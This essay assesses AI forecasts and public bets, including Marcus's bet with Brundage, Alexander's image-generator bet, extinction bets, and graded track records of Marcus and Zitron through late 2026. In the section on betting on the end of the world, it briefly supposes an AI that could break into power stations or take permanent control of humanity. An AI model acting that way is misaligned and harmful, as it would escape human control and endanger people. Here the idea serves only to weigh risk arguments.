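Both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Brundage's break-even point is still 91% as long as he prefers his own choice, but he will lose less by being wrong than he would in an ordinary cash bet. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. If they were right, a cash bet with the same stakes would have cost him $16,260 on average (0.83 × 20,000 − 0.17 × 2,000).

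A panel of judges will decide, and it may take months. The judges can count a task as solved if AI could do it with about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The AI can be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". The table gives a rough assessment a year later.

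| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarize it without inventing anything | Matter of judgment |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Matter of judgment |
| 3. Write obituaries as good as those in *The New York Times*, without obvious fabrications | Matter of judgment |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Probably unsolved |
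| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Matter of judgment |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Close, but "bug-free" is hard to establish |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | Matter of judgment |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Matter of judgment |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable |
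| 10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably solved |

Brundage's case is strongest on the last task. Alpöge and Claude produced millions of lines of machine-checked mathematics for the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians have used OpenAI's Codex to turn proofs from their own papers into Lean. But a later clarification requires the AI to succeed on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeded with 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰).

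Marcus had used the same task in an earlier offer to Elon Musk, and the prediction site Manifold has a question on whether AI will be able to do it in 2029. The question's creator will accept a 75% success rate. A system that could translate 80% of proofs would pass on Manifold but have about a 1% chance of passing Brundage's test, although both nominally test the same ability.

Programming has also advanced a long way. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) describes MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from METR and the research group Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of them in 14 hours for $251, and the two groups estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. In July, however, no model could do the hardest tasks. The bet also requires code that is reliably free of bugs, and a program can pass all its tests and still have bugs.

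The video game task looks harder. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. Video games also require players to learn from experience.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is a candidate for the discovery task. In *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem*, Mink (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents solved a famous problem about these equations in 88 hours. Brundage could point out that this took far less human guidance than the Riemann proof. Marcus could answer that mathematics has no Nobel Prize, that solving an old problem is different from shifting a paradigm, and that two mathematicians who had spent a year on the same approach were disputing the credit.

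The judges' opinion of AI's books, screenplays and discoveries could decide the bet. If AI managed only the other tasks, it would have done seven, and Brundage would lose. He needs it to succeed in at least one of those three, or two if it still can't learn new video games. According to an archive of his posts, Scott Alexander thought Brundage had been too easy on Marcus, since AI could make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 and Marcus might still win because it couldn't write a Pulitzer-quality book. A win for Marcus would show that AI had not matched exceptional people at nearly everything. It would be weak evidence for his theory that LLMs cannot generalize, since they could do far more than that theory allows and still fail to write an Oscar-quality screenplay.

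Marcus has another bet, due sooner, on Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis. Forecasting on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025) closes on December 31, 2026.

### Foxes in lipstick

Alexander made the best-known settled bet about the skeptics' claims in June 2022 and won it in 2025. He bet against a reader called Vitor, not Marcus, though both had made much the same criticism of image generators, which was that they put the right objects in a picture but muddled which object went where. Vitor thought that truly solving this problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence.

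They bet $100. On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image generator and produce ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures matched the prompt in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had already got three of the five pictures right. Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he counted a robot in a hat as a farmer. Readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures, and they judged one of the five correct. Alexander agreed to wait until 2025.

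The table shows Surge's grades for the first two models. Alexander graded the last one himself, and Gwern agreed that he had won.

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
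| Digital art: a child in a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | No | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | Yes | Yes |

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander conceded that the graders had been right to reject the earlier models, which he now thought had got some pictures right by coincidence. The terms made it possible to win that way, since a model had ten tries at each prompt and needed to succeed on only three of the five. A model that drew each picture correctly only 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about a 77% chance of managing this for three or more prompts, so it could win the bet while being useless to an illustrator. GPT-4o got all five right on the first try.

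Marcus objected to the 2022 announcement and suggested that Google had "snookered" Alexander. Alexander replied that he had begged for access and that a Google employee had run his prompts as a favor. But he accepted Marcus's point that five examples are too few to be very sure of anything. A model that could draw only 55% of such scenes would still get all five right about one time in 20.

Marcus disputed Alexander's final victory too. A comment on Astral Codex Ten, apparently by Marcus, said his main claim in 2022 had been that scaling up training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. Alexander's bet didn't test that claim, but it did test Vitor's, as far as five prompts can. GPT-4o drew the scenes without anything like human-level intelligence, so drawing them was not AI-complete.

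### Offers nobody accepted

Marcus has tried several times to bet with Musk. After Musk suggested that AGI might arrive by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus had listed five things that he thought AI would not be able to do by 2029, including answering hard questions about a new novel and translating mathematical proofs. Musk would have won if AI could do three of them.

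Musk did not accept the bet, although forecasters thought he would probably win. Alexander said in 2022 that anyone with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by taking it in Musk's place. By January 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of at least three successes before 2030 at 96%.

Musk made a much bolder forecast in April 2024, when he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus explained that he had offered to bet $1 million against this and that the investor Damion Hankejh had offered to raise the bet to $10 million. On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) said he had offered $1 million again and that Musk had not answered either time.

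The offers are good evidence that Marcus believes what he says, since he could not easily afford to lose. Musk's silence is harder to interpret, because he ignored both a bet he would have lost and one that forecasters expected him to win, and a million dollars is too little money to matter to him.

In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer, who thinks AI has transformed very little, offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which would have to hold. Here are some of them:

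- unemployment is no higher than 18%
- output is between 30% lower and 35% higher than in February 2026, after inflation
- labor productivity has grown by no more than 20% over the three years, and by no more than 8% in any one of them
- no occupational category has lost half its jobs
- employment in professional and business services has fallen by no more than 35%

These limits are loose enough that deBoer would still win if productivity grew by 6% a year, several times its usual rate. Yet Manifold's users gave him only a 61% chance of winning, and the economist Arnold Kling gave him about 60%. With 17 conditions, small risks add up. If each condition had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all held would be 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%.

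In *AI and the Economy*, Kling thought the condition about occupations was rash, because some tiny category might lose half its jobs for reasons specific to it. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer explained why he had set the other limits so wide. Unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and he did not want to lose the bet because of a similar disaster.

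Alexander would not bet on 2029. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his reply that he expected AGI in the early 2030s and that its largest economic effects might take a few years more. He offered to make the same bet for 2036, but the two men do not appear to have agreed on a date. The exchange still showed that Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, did not expect the economy to be unrecognizable by early 2029.

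### Betting on the end of the world

Bets on films, foxes and unemployment mostly test the risk argument's first claim, that AI will soon outperform people broadly. They provide little evidence about whether people could control such a system. An AI that failed at screenplays could still be very good at breaking into power stations, and one that passed all ten of Brundage's tests might do exactly what its owners wanted. A company could also have a dangerous model in its own data center while all 17 of deBoer's conditions held.

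A few people have bet on human extinction. Since nobody could collect after the end of the world, the person who expects humanity to survive pays first. Bryan Caplan, an economist who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, paid Greg Colbourn $250 in one such bet, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if there are still humans on the surface of the Earth on January 1, 2030. Caplan has had a bet on the same question with Yudkowsky since 2017. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another of Colbourn's bets, for €10,000, on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. It quotes him as putting the chance of doom at about 90% if AGI arrives.

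Caplan teases people who fear AI for not borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. That is a fair challenge to someone as pessimistic as Colbourn, but most safety writers think extinction is less likely. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the chance of extinction at p should agree to repay at most $250 ÷ (1 − p) for $250 now.

| Chance of extinction by 2030 | Highest repayment worth accepting |
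|---|---|
| 50% | $500 |
| 20% | $313 |
| 10% | $278 |
| 1% | $253 |

Caplan's terms are attractive only to people who think extinction by 2030 is more likely than not. Someone who put the chance at 20% would be terrified but should still refuse the bet. At 1%, the stakes would have to be about $3, which is less than the money could earn in a savings account.

The criteria also leave out much of what safety writers fear. Caplan would still collect his $500 if an AI took permanent control but let people live. He has a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, on whether AI will have dramatic effects by the end of 2044. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky can win whether those effects are wonderful or terrible, so a win for Karnofsky would not by itself show that AI was dangerous.

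Caplan will win his bet if humanity survives to 2030, but that will be weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction by then was equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Humanity would probably survive in either case, so its survival should lower that person's belief in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%.

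## Marcus's predictions scored

Bets will settle only a handful of Marcus's forecasts. He makes many more in his newsletter, where he lists his predictions for each new year and grades the previous year's. By his count, he got all seven of his main predictions for 2024 right, and 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025. Others have scored him lower, and much of the difference comes from how they count.

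### How a record can mislead

Marcus has published hundreds of posts, so he had to choose which claims to count. His score of seven out of seven for 2024 leaves out his doubt that OpenAI would manage another big funding round. OpenAI then raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion, and Marcus acknowledged in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that he had been "flat out wrong about investors".

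In August 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Two ways it might all fall apart* that he still expected the whole thing to collapse "sooner or later". That forecast has no deadline, so it can't be proven wrong, however long the good news for AI companies lasts. In 2023 he had suggested that people might someday see OpenAI as the WeWork of AI. Investors valued WeWork, an office-rental company, at $47 billion in 2019, and it went bankrupt four years later. At the end of 2024, Marcus conceded that OpenAI had not gone the same way. He revived the comparison in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026), this time for the leading AI companies in general, and noted that OpenAI had postponed its public share offering until 2027.

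Anyone who grades their own forecasts also decides afterwards what the loose words meant.

Safe predictions cause a different problem, which even the Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) can miss. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 predictions and gives each a 95% chance. Seventeen are things that nearly everyone expects, such as that copyright lawsuits will continue, and they all happen. The other three are market crashes, and none of them happens. The score is

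(17 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.14

Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so the forecaster looks skilled. But on the three crashes alone, the forecaster scores 0.90 and the person who said 50% still scores 0.25. The three confident misses are hard to see in the overall score because the forecaster got the 17 easy questions right. Comparing the forecaster with other informed people would reveal the misses, because they would also have done well on the easy questions.

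Marcus usually gives confidence levels rather than probabilities, so nobody can calculate his exact score. If "high confidence" means 90%, then 16 hits out of 17 would give him a Brier score of about 0.06, which is excellent. But this calculation relies on his own grading and doesn't account for how easy the questions were.

### Seven out of seven for 2024

Marcus tweeted a summary of his seven predictions for 2024 in March, more than two months into the year. At the end of the year he called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model.

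In 2025 he asked for a critique from Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many safety writers post. Habryka reversed each prediction and asked whether the original or its opposite described 2024 better. He scored each prediction between 0 and 1.

| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's mark | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from over ten companies |
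| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little "moat" (a lasting advantage over rivals) | 0.8 | Unclear, since the leading companies had kept their places |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies were taking up AI extremely fast |
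| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | NVIDIA made enormous profits, and few companies shared the rest |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Marcus called the critique uncharitable and biased, and on some points he has a case.

His complaint about profits is fair. He was writing about the companies that make models, most of which were losing money, and his own review of the year excluded chipmakers. He also deserves some credit for doubting that GPT-5 would come out in 2024. It did not, though in January of that year a prediction market had given it a 76% chance. But he mentioned GPT-5 only in parentheses, after predicting "no massive advance". METR later estimated that o3 could complete software tasks about 18 times as long as GPT-4 could. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following year, so whether it counts as a 2024 advance depends on whether the prediction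 covers announcements or only releases.

Adoption is hard to judge for a similar reason. Marcus said that a company running a trial has not adopted anything, and that many trials had disappointed the companies that paid for them. Habryka thought almost every company was rushing to put AI into its products. Neither could have known within a few months whether the adoption would last. Anthropic's later growth came mostly from business customers, which suggests that much of the adoption did last.

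Giving Marcus half a mark for each of these three disputed predictions raises his total to 4.65. Habryka allowed that someone could defend a score of four or, at a stretch, five.

The two men also compared Marcus's prediction with different people's expectations. Seven to ten models as good as GPT-4 had sounded like a lot to the people Marcus was arguing with. Some people in Habryka's circle had expected dozens since mid-2023, based on their estimates of how many chips NVIDIA would make. Marcus would have earned a full mark if he had written "at least seven".

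### Sixteen out of seventeen for 2025

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. Labeling them was an improvement, because readers could see which forecasts he was most confident in. At the end of the year, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

Many of these predictions were safe. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would "continue", such as hallucinations, reasoning errors, copyright lawsuits or the lack of American regulation. A forecaster who expects next year to resemble this one will usually be right but will miss the most important changes.

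Predicting no change is more impressive when prominent people are promising change. Musk had promised superhuman AI, and Altman had promised agents. Marcus predicted no AGI and said agents would be "endlessly hyped" but unreliable outside very narrow uses. He was right about both, and anyone making plans would have done better to rely on his forecasts than on Musk's or Altman's.

His most useful forecast for 2025 was probably one of the two he labeled "low confidence", though it doesn't count toward his 16 out of 17. He thought there might be no huge leap across the board that year, and that models like o1 might become quite good at tasks for which developers can create high-quality synthetic data (training examples that a computer generates), but only slightly better than GPT-4 at everything else. GPT-5 arrived but disappointed people who had expected a leap, and models improved fastest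 in mathematics and programming. He was too pessimistic about other fields, but this forecast was more informative about 2025 than a prediction that lawsuits would continue.

He was less successful with a medium-confidence forecast that 2025 "could well be the year" when major AI companies' valuations started to fall. NVIDIA's shares were still setting records in October 2026. Marcus could reasonably argue that this wasn't a miss, since "could well be" allows for the opposite.

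### 2,218 claims graded by machine

Annual lists cover only a small part of what Marcus writes. The largest check of his record so far is davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026). Davegoldblatt collected all 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts on Marcus's newsletter, and Claude and ChatGPT graded them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Davegoldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong and did best when he was specific and technical.

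Davegoldblatt gave two examples in a Hacker News forum discussion that frontpage reproduces. The models marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. The figures can't be compared directly, because a claim that isn't supported may be undecided rather than false.

The grading is weak evidence because no person checked the verdicts. Claude produced the main results from its own judgment and recorded no reasons or sources. ChatGPT did a second, more cautious analysis that sorted the claims into 164 themes. That analysis relied on documents from AI companies, which, as one commenter pointed out, rarely confirm criticism of themselves on their own blogs.

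The same commenter asked why Claude had marked as "supported" a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and may cause deaths. Davegoldblatt replied that real evidence for the claim existed but the dataset didn't show it, and called the project closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies Marcus criticizes most, though nobody has shown that this affected the grades.

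If Marcus is right that LLMs are unreliable, their approval is only weak evidence that his claims are correct. People could check a random sample of the grades to see how far to trust them. If they looked up the evidence for 100 claims and agreed with Claude on 90, the rate of agreement across all the claims would probably be between about 84% and 96%.

Even with better grading, the score would include trivial claims. One critic in the discussion listed several that Claude had marked as supported, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Marcus was describing a mistake in an AI-generated video, and nobody would disagree with him. Each such claim counts as much as a forecast about the future of the industry.

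Repetition also distorts the totals. Most of the 120 claims about hallucinations will be true or false together, so they are not independent predictions. Suppose a writer makes one correct claim 90 times and ten different incorrect claims once each. The writer is right 90% of the time if every repetition counts, but about 9% of the time (1 ÷ 11) if each distinct claim counts once. A fairer dataset would group equivalent claims and grade each group once.

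### Why he does better on technology than on timing

Marcus can test a claim about hallucinations himself. If he questions a new model and it invents an answer, he has shown that the problem still exists, even though the model does this less often than the previous one did.

Predicting a collapse requires predicting when many investors will change their minds, and Marcus has no special knowledge of that. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) said in November that the hard part had always been the psychology and not the economics, and that he "couldn't really say" when people would notice. He admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected.

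The models graded his bubble claims eight months before that post, when share prices were still rising. Some of the 41% they marked as contradicted might get a better grade now. A forecast with no date shouldn't count as contradicted just because the event hasn't happened yet, but it also shouldn't earn credit if the event eventually happens.

Marcus's technical claims also do worse when he goes beyond describing a model's present failures, which are weak evidence of what the next model will do. Davegoldblatt found that Marcus's claims that deep learning is hitting a wall had the least support from the evidence, and that Marcus made them more often as the evidence against them grew.

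Marcus's examples of failures sometimes don't apply to the best current model. When he complained in February 2025 that ChatGPT had left several states out of a table of all 50, he was using the free version. Benjamin Todd found that o1, already available for $20 a month, listed them all, though he agreed with Marcus that agents were not yet working well. Whether Marcus's claim about the table was true depends on whether he meant the model most people used or the best one they could buy, which matters more to someone worried about AI risk.

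### The forecasts for 2026

Marcus took more chances with 2026. The table grades his forecasts as of December 5.

| Forecast | Result so far | How risky it was |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Right for 2026, by his definition | Safe for 2026, less so for 2027 |
| Home robots such as Optimus and Figure will be all demonstration and "very little product" | Too vague to grade | He gave no number of robots |
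| Work on neurosymbolic AI and world models (systems that learn how their surroundings behave) will increase | Right | Safe |
| People will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble | Mostly wrong | Risky |
| The backlash against AI will grow, and AI will be an issue in the midterm elections | Right | Fairly risky |
| Trump may eventually distance himself from AI because of the backlash | Not clearly | Has no deadline |
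| These predictions will be less accurate than those for 2025 | Probably right | Hard to lose |

Marcus's definition of AGI requires human-level reliability as well as flexibility. AI agents helped prove famous theorems in 2026, but expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents wrote in July. Someone with a looser definition could say that AGI has arrived, but Marcus stated his definition in advance.

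He gets little credit for this one, because he said himself that few people would publicly disagree. Being right about AGI every year is also weaker evidence than it seems. If AGI arrived in 2032, someone who had predicted "not this year" every year from 2023 would have been right nine times out of ten, and wrong only in the year when people most needed a warning. His forecast for 2027 is a better test, partly because the AI 2027 scenario has superintelligence arriving by the end of that year.

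### The midterms

The forecast about the elections was his clearest success. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reported that voters had "overwhelmingly backed data center moratoriums". Two days after the vote, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). According to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026), investors feared that newly elected Democratic governors would pause construction. UBS analysts estimated that such pauses could put about 30% of the data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*).

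Marcus had made this forecast almost a year earlier, naming both the backlash and the election. Other people also expected AI to become a political issue, but his forecast could have been wrong, and it clearly came true.

### The peak of the bubble

Marcus said that the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI in September 2025 would look in hindsight like "the beginning of the end". He added that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the forecast hard to grade.

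Oracle's share price strongly supports him. *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the shares had fallen by about 61% since he called the deal "peak bubble". On December 4 they dropped to their lowest price in more than three years, after a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026).

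NVIDIA's share price fits his date much less well. It reached its all-time high on October 6, 2026, more than a year after the supposed peak, and then fell 47.5% by November 20. Bomey puts the loss at more than $2.5 trillion, which implies that NVIDIA was still worth roughly $2.8 trillion. The company had been worth more than $4 trillion in September 2025, when Marcus called the peak, so an investor who sold then would have avoided a large loss. But an investor who sold in August 2023, when Marcus first warned that generative AI might be a financial dud, would have lost out, because even after the fall NVIDIA was worth more than twice what it had been that month. Marcus's 2025 warning therefore looks much better than his 2023 one, although he made nearly the same argument both times.

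He also didn't foresee much of what caused the fall. Besides the election, investors were reacting to tighter credit and to a scandal over the conduct of NVIDIA's chief executive. In a headline note on November 9, Marcus (2026) wrote of the scandal, "None of this was on my bingo card." He had argued that companies couldn't keep buying chips without profiting from them, and a lack of profits may have made the shares fragile. But he deserves less credit for the prediction because an unrelated shock helped it come true.

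As prices dropped, his forecasts became bolder. He wrote on November 13 that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Three days later he said it "pretty much looks like game over" for the current bubble and doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares during a crash.

Anthropic's record share sale went ahead on November 19, at $83 a share. The company ended the day worth $1.3 trillion, so Marcus was right about the valuation. The shares fell 8.5% the next day, to $88.91, and he briefly looked right about the market too. But Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that AI shares were recovering by December 1. The next morning Anthropic traded at $112.71, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). That was 36% above the sale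 price and implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. Two days later the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell another 2.4%.

These swings are too recent to show whether the bubble has burst. But 2025 was not the peak for the company at the center of the boom, and in late 2026 investors were still willing to pay record sums for shares in a company that makes LLMs. On its natural reading, Marcus's forecast is wrong so far, though if prices keep falling for years, historians might still date the loss of confidence to September 2025, as he did.

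His last prediction was that he would do worse in 2026 than in 2025, because he thought researchers had become more open to new ideas, which made real progress more likely. By the grades in the table, he got three of his other six forecasts right, compared with the 16 out of 17 he awarded himself for 2025. His score was lower partly because the grader was stricter and partly because he had said more that could turn out to be wrong.

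## Predictions of collapse and of slow change scored

Marcus lists his forecasts and grades them himself. Zitron scatters his through very long posts, so anyone scoring them has to find them first. In *2025, A Retrospective* (Zitron, 2025), he put his output for the year at more than 440,000 words. Narayanan and Kapoor are also hard to score, because they rarely put dates on their predictions.

### Luu's review of Zitron

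Dan Luu, a former Google employee who had already scored the predictions of famous futurists, did the same for Zitron in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu had seen a Reddit post mocking Zitron's failed predictions and suspected that its author, an AI enthusiast, might have chosen them unfairly. So Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu thought ChatGPT had misread some of them, mostly in ways that made Zitron look wrong. Luu left out predictions that could not be disproved or were bound to come true.

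Luu concludes that Zitron "is wrong on the predictions and also wrong on the reasoning". Luu's main example is a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Zitron said that big technology companies such as Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into their products out of desperation.

| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 |
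|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 17% | 18% |

Zitron could answer that some of this growth came from AI companies spending investors' money. By his own figures, OpenAI paid Microsoft $8.67 billion to run its models in the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft's revenue rose by $43 billion that year, so even if the whole payment was new business, it would account for only about a fifth of the increase. He has a better case on costs. Meta's operating profit grew by just 10% in the first half of 2026 while its revenue grew by 30%, which means its costs rose by about 45%. That may be a sign that AI is expensive, but Meta is still growing.

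Zitron's forecast about Google's chatbot, Gemini, was even further off. Google hoped for 500 million users by the end of 2025, a goal Zitron thought so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over it. Gemini reached 750 million. That figure doesn't show how much people used Gemini, and Google can easily put the chatbot in front of people who came for something else. But Zitron had said Google was doing that, which should have made 500 million an easy target. Luu credits a reader, Dennis Snell, with noticing this inconsistency.

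Zitron also saw no realistic buyer for the coding company Cursor, which then sold for $60 billion.

Zitron's claims about the models matter more to the risk argument than his claims about companies. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) quotes him writing in the summer of 2024 that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". In December 2024 he said its products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu points out that these statements together imply almost no progress between December 2023 and January 2026, even allowing for some exaggeration. Over roughly that period, the length of software tasks the best models could complete rose from minutes to hours. Zitron has occasionally made concessions, as in IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies,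 and more*, where he allowed that models "might be better at coding".

He argued that AI had peaked because developers had reduced hallucinations about as far as they could, which would hold AI at its 2024 level. Luu wrote in 2024 that a programmer could already get around this limit by running a model in a loop until its code compiled and passed its tests. The tests catch many of the model's mistakes, much as Lean does in mathematics.

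### How far to trust the review

Luu is a hostile scorer who repeatedly calls Zitron's arguments nonsense in the review and, on the first attempt, stopped watching the November 2024 talk after 90 seconds. Luu does not work for an AI company and owns AI shares mainly through index funds, but nobody else graded the predictions independently.

The sample is a bigger weakness, because ChatGPT may have favored dramatic statements that people had already quoted and argued about, and those could easily be less accurate than the rest. Luu expected the review to contain several errors and corrected one after publication, when a reader pointed out that a prediction Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. Such mistakes could change individual grades but not the figures for Meta's revenue or Gemini's users, which anyone can look up.

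Luu also treats Zitron's insults as statements of confidence, and would put some of them at 99.9999% or higher. A single miss at that level would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But Zitron insults many people, and saying that Pichai should be fired might mean only that he is 95% sure. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time still misses one prediction in 20, so a fair test would count every claim Zitron made in that tone, including the ones that came true.

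The Reddit poster marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had actually predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. Luu still gave him no credit. OpenAI itself expected to spend more than it earned, and a company in that position has to find money or fail. Marcus counted many similarly safe predictions as successes, so his grades for himself can't be compared with Luu's verdict on Zitron.

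The Argument instead compared Zitron's early posts with his recent ones, and was almost as critical. Zitron asked "Have we reached Peak AI?" in March 2024 and wrote that things were "beginning to unwind" in April 2026. In the early posts he quoted companies that said AI had done nothing for their revenue. By 2026 many more companies were paying for AI, and he relied more on accusations of fraud. He suspected that OpenAI counts free tokens as revenue, though he admitted he had no proof. The audited accounts OpenAI would publish for a share offering would settle this, but it has postponed the offering until 2027.

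The Argument also pointed out that he predicts a glut of data centers while reporting that companies aren't building many of the ones they promised. Both claims could be partly true, but the more he is right about delays, the smaller the glut will be.

### Was 2026 the year of the collapse?

Zitron's retrospective on 2025 lists warnings he gave before others did, and no mistakes. The best of these warnings came on September 12, 2025, when he argued that OpenAI couldn't afford its $300 billion deal with Oracle and that Oracle didn't have the capacity to fulfill it. Oracle's shares had lost well over half their value by November 2026. It is still unclear whether OpenAI will fail to pay.

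When *Vanity Fair* asked Ed Zitron about his wrong predictions, he said he had learned a lot in two years, according to Heer's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* In the same interview, he estimated that LLMs, without "all of the insane financialization", are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. Anthropic alone took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That doesn't refute his estimate, though, because he can attribute any revenue above $30 billion to financialization.

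At one point he decided that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dated predictions afterwards. Conditions can be a good substitute for dates if people can check them. In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron (2025) refused to give a strict timeline but listed events he thought would have to happen before the AI era was "truly done". He defined the burst as big technology companies pulling away, investment drying up, and AI companies dying because they couldn't raise money, go public or find a buyer. He was trying to describe the 18 months to February 2027.

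Zitron soon went back to giving dates. In late 2025, he wrote in *Premium*, the paid edition of his newsletter, that the bubble could burst in weeks, months or another year. On December 22, he was more definite in *Premium*: "I believe that 2026 is the year when everything begins to collapse" (Zitron, 2025). In January, he called this "a strong gut instinct" in *Monologue*, an episode of his podcast (Zitron, 2026).

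The table compares some of his conditions from August 2025 with events up to December 5, 2026.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's growth slows | Quarterly revenue was up 73% on the year early in 2026; the shares lost almost half their value in the fall |
| Funding for AI dries up | OpenAI announced in March that it had raised $122 billion |
| OpenAI or Anthropic collapses | Neither did |
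| Going public is "nigh-on impossible" for them | Anthropic held the largest share offering ever |
| A big technology company ends its AI spending spree | Meta announced plans in October to raise nearly $100 billion by selling shares |

The NVIDIA revenue figure comes from *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026), and Zitron himself reported Meta's plans. By Zitron's own definition, the bubble has not burst. He said AI companies would be unable to raise money, go public or sell themselves, but since then OpenAI has raised money, Anthropic has gone public and Cursor has sold itself.

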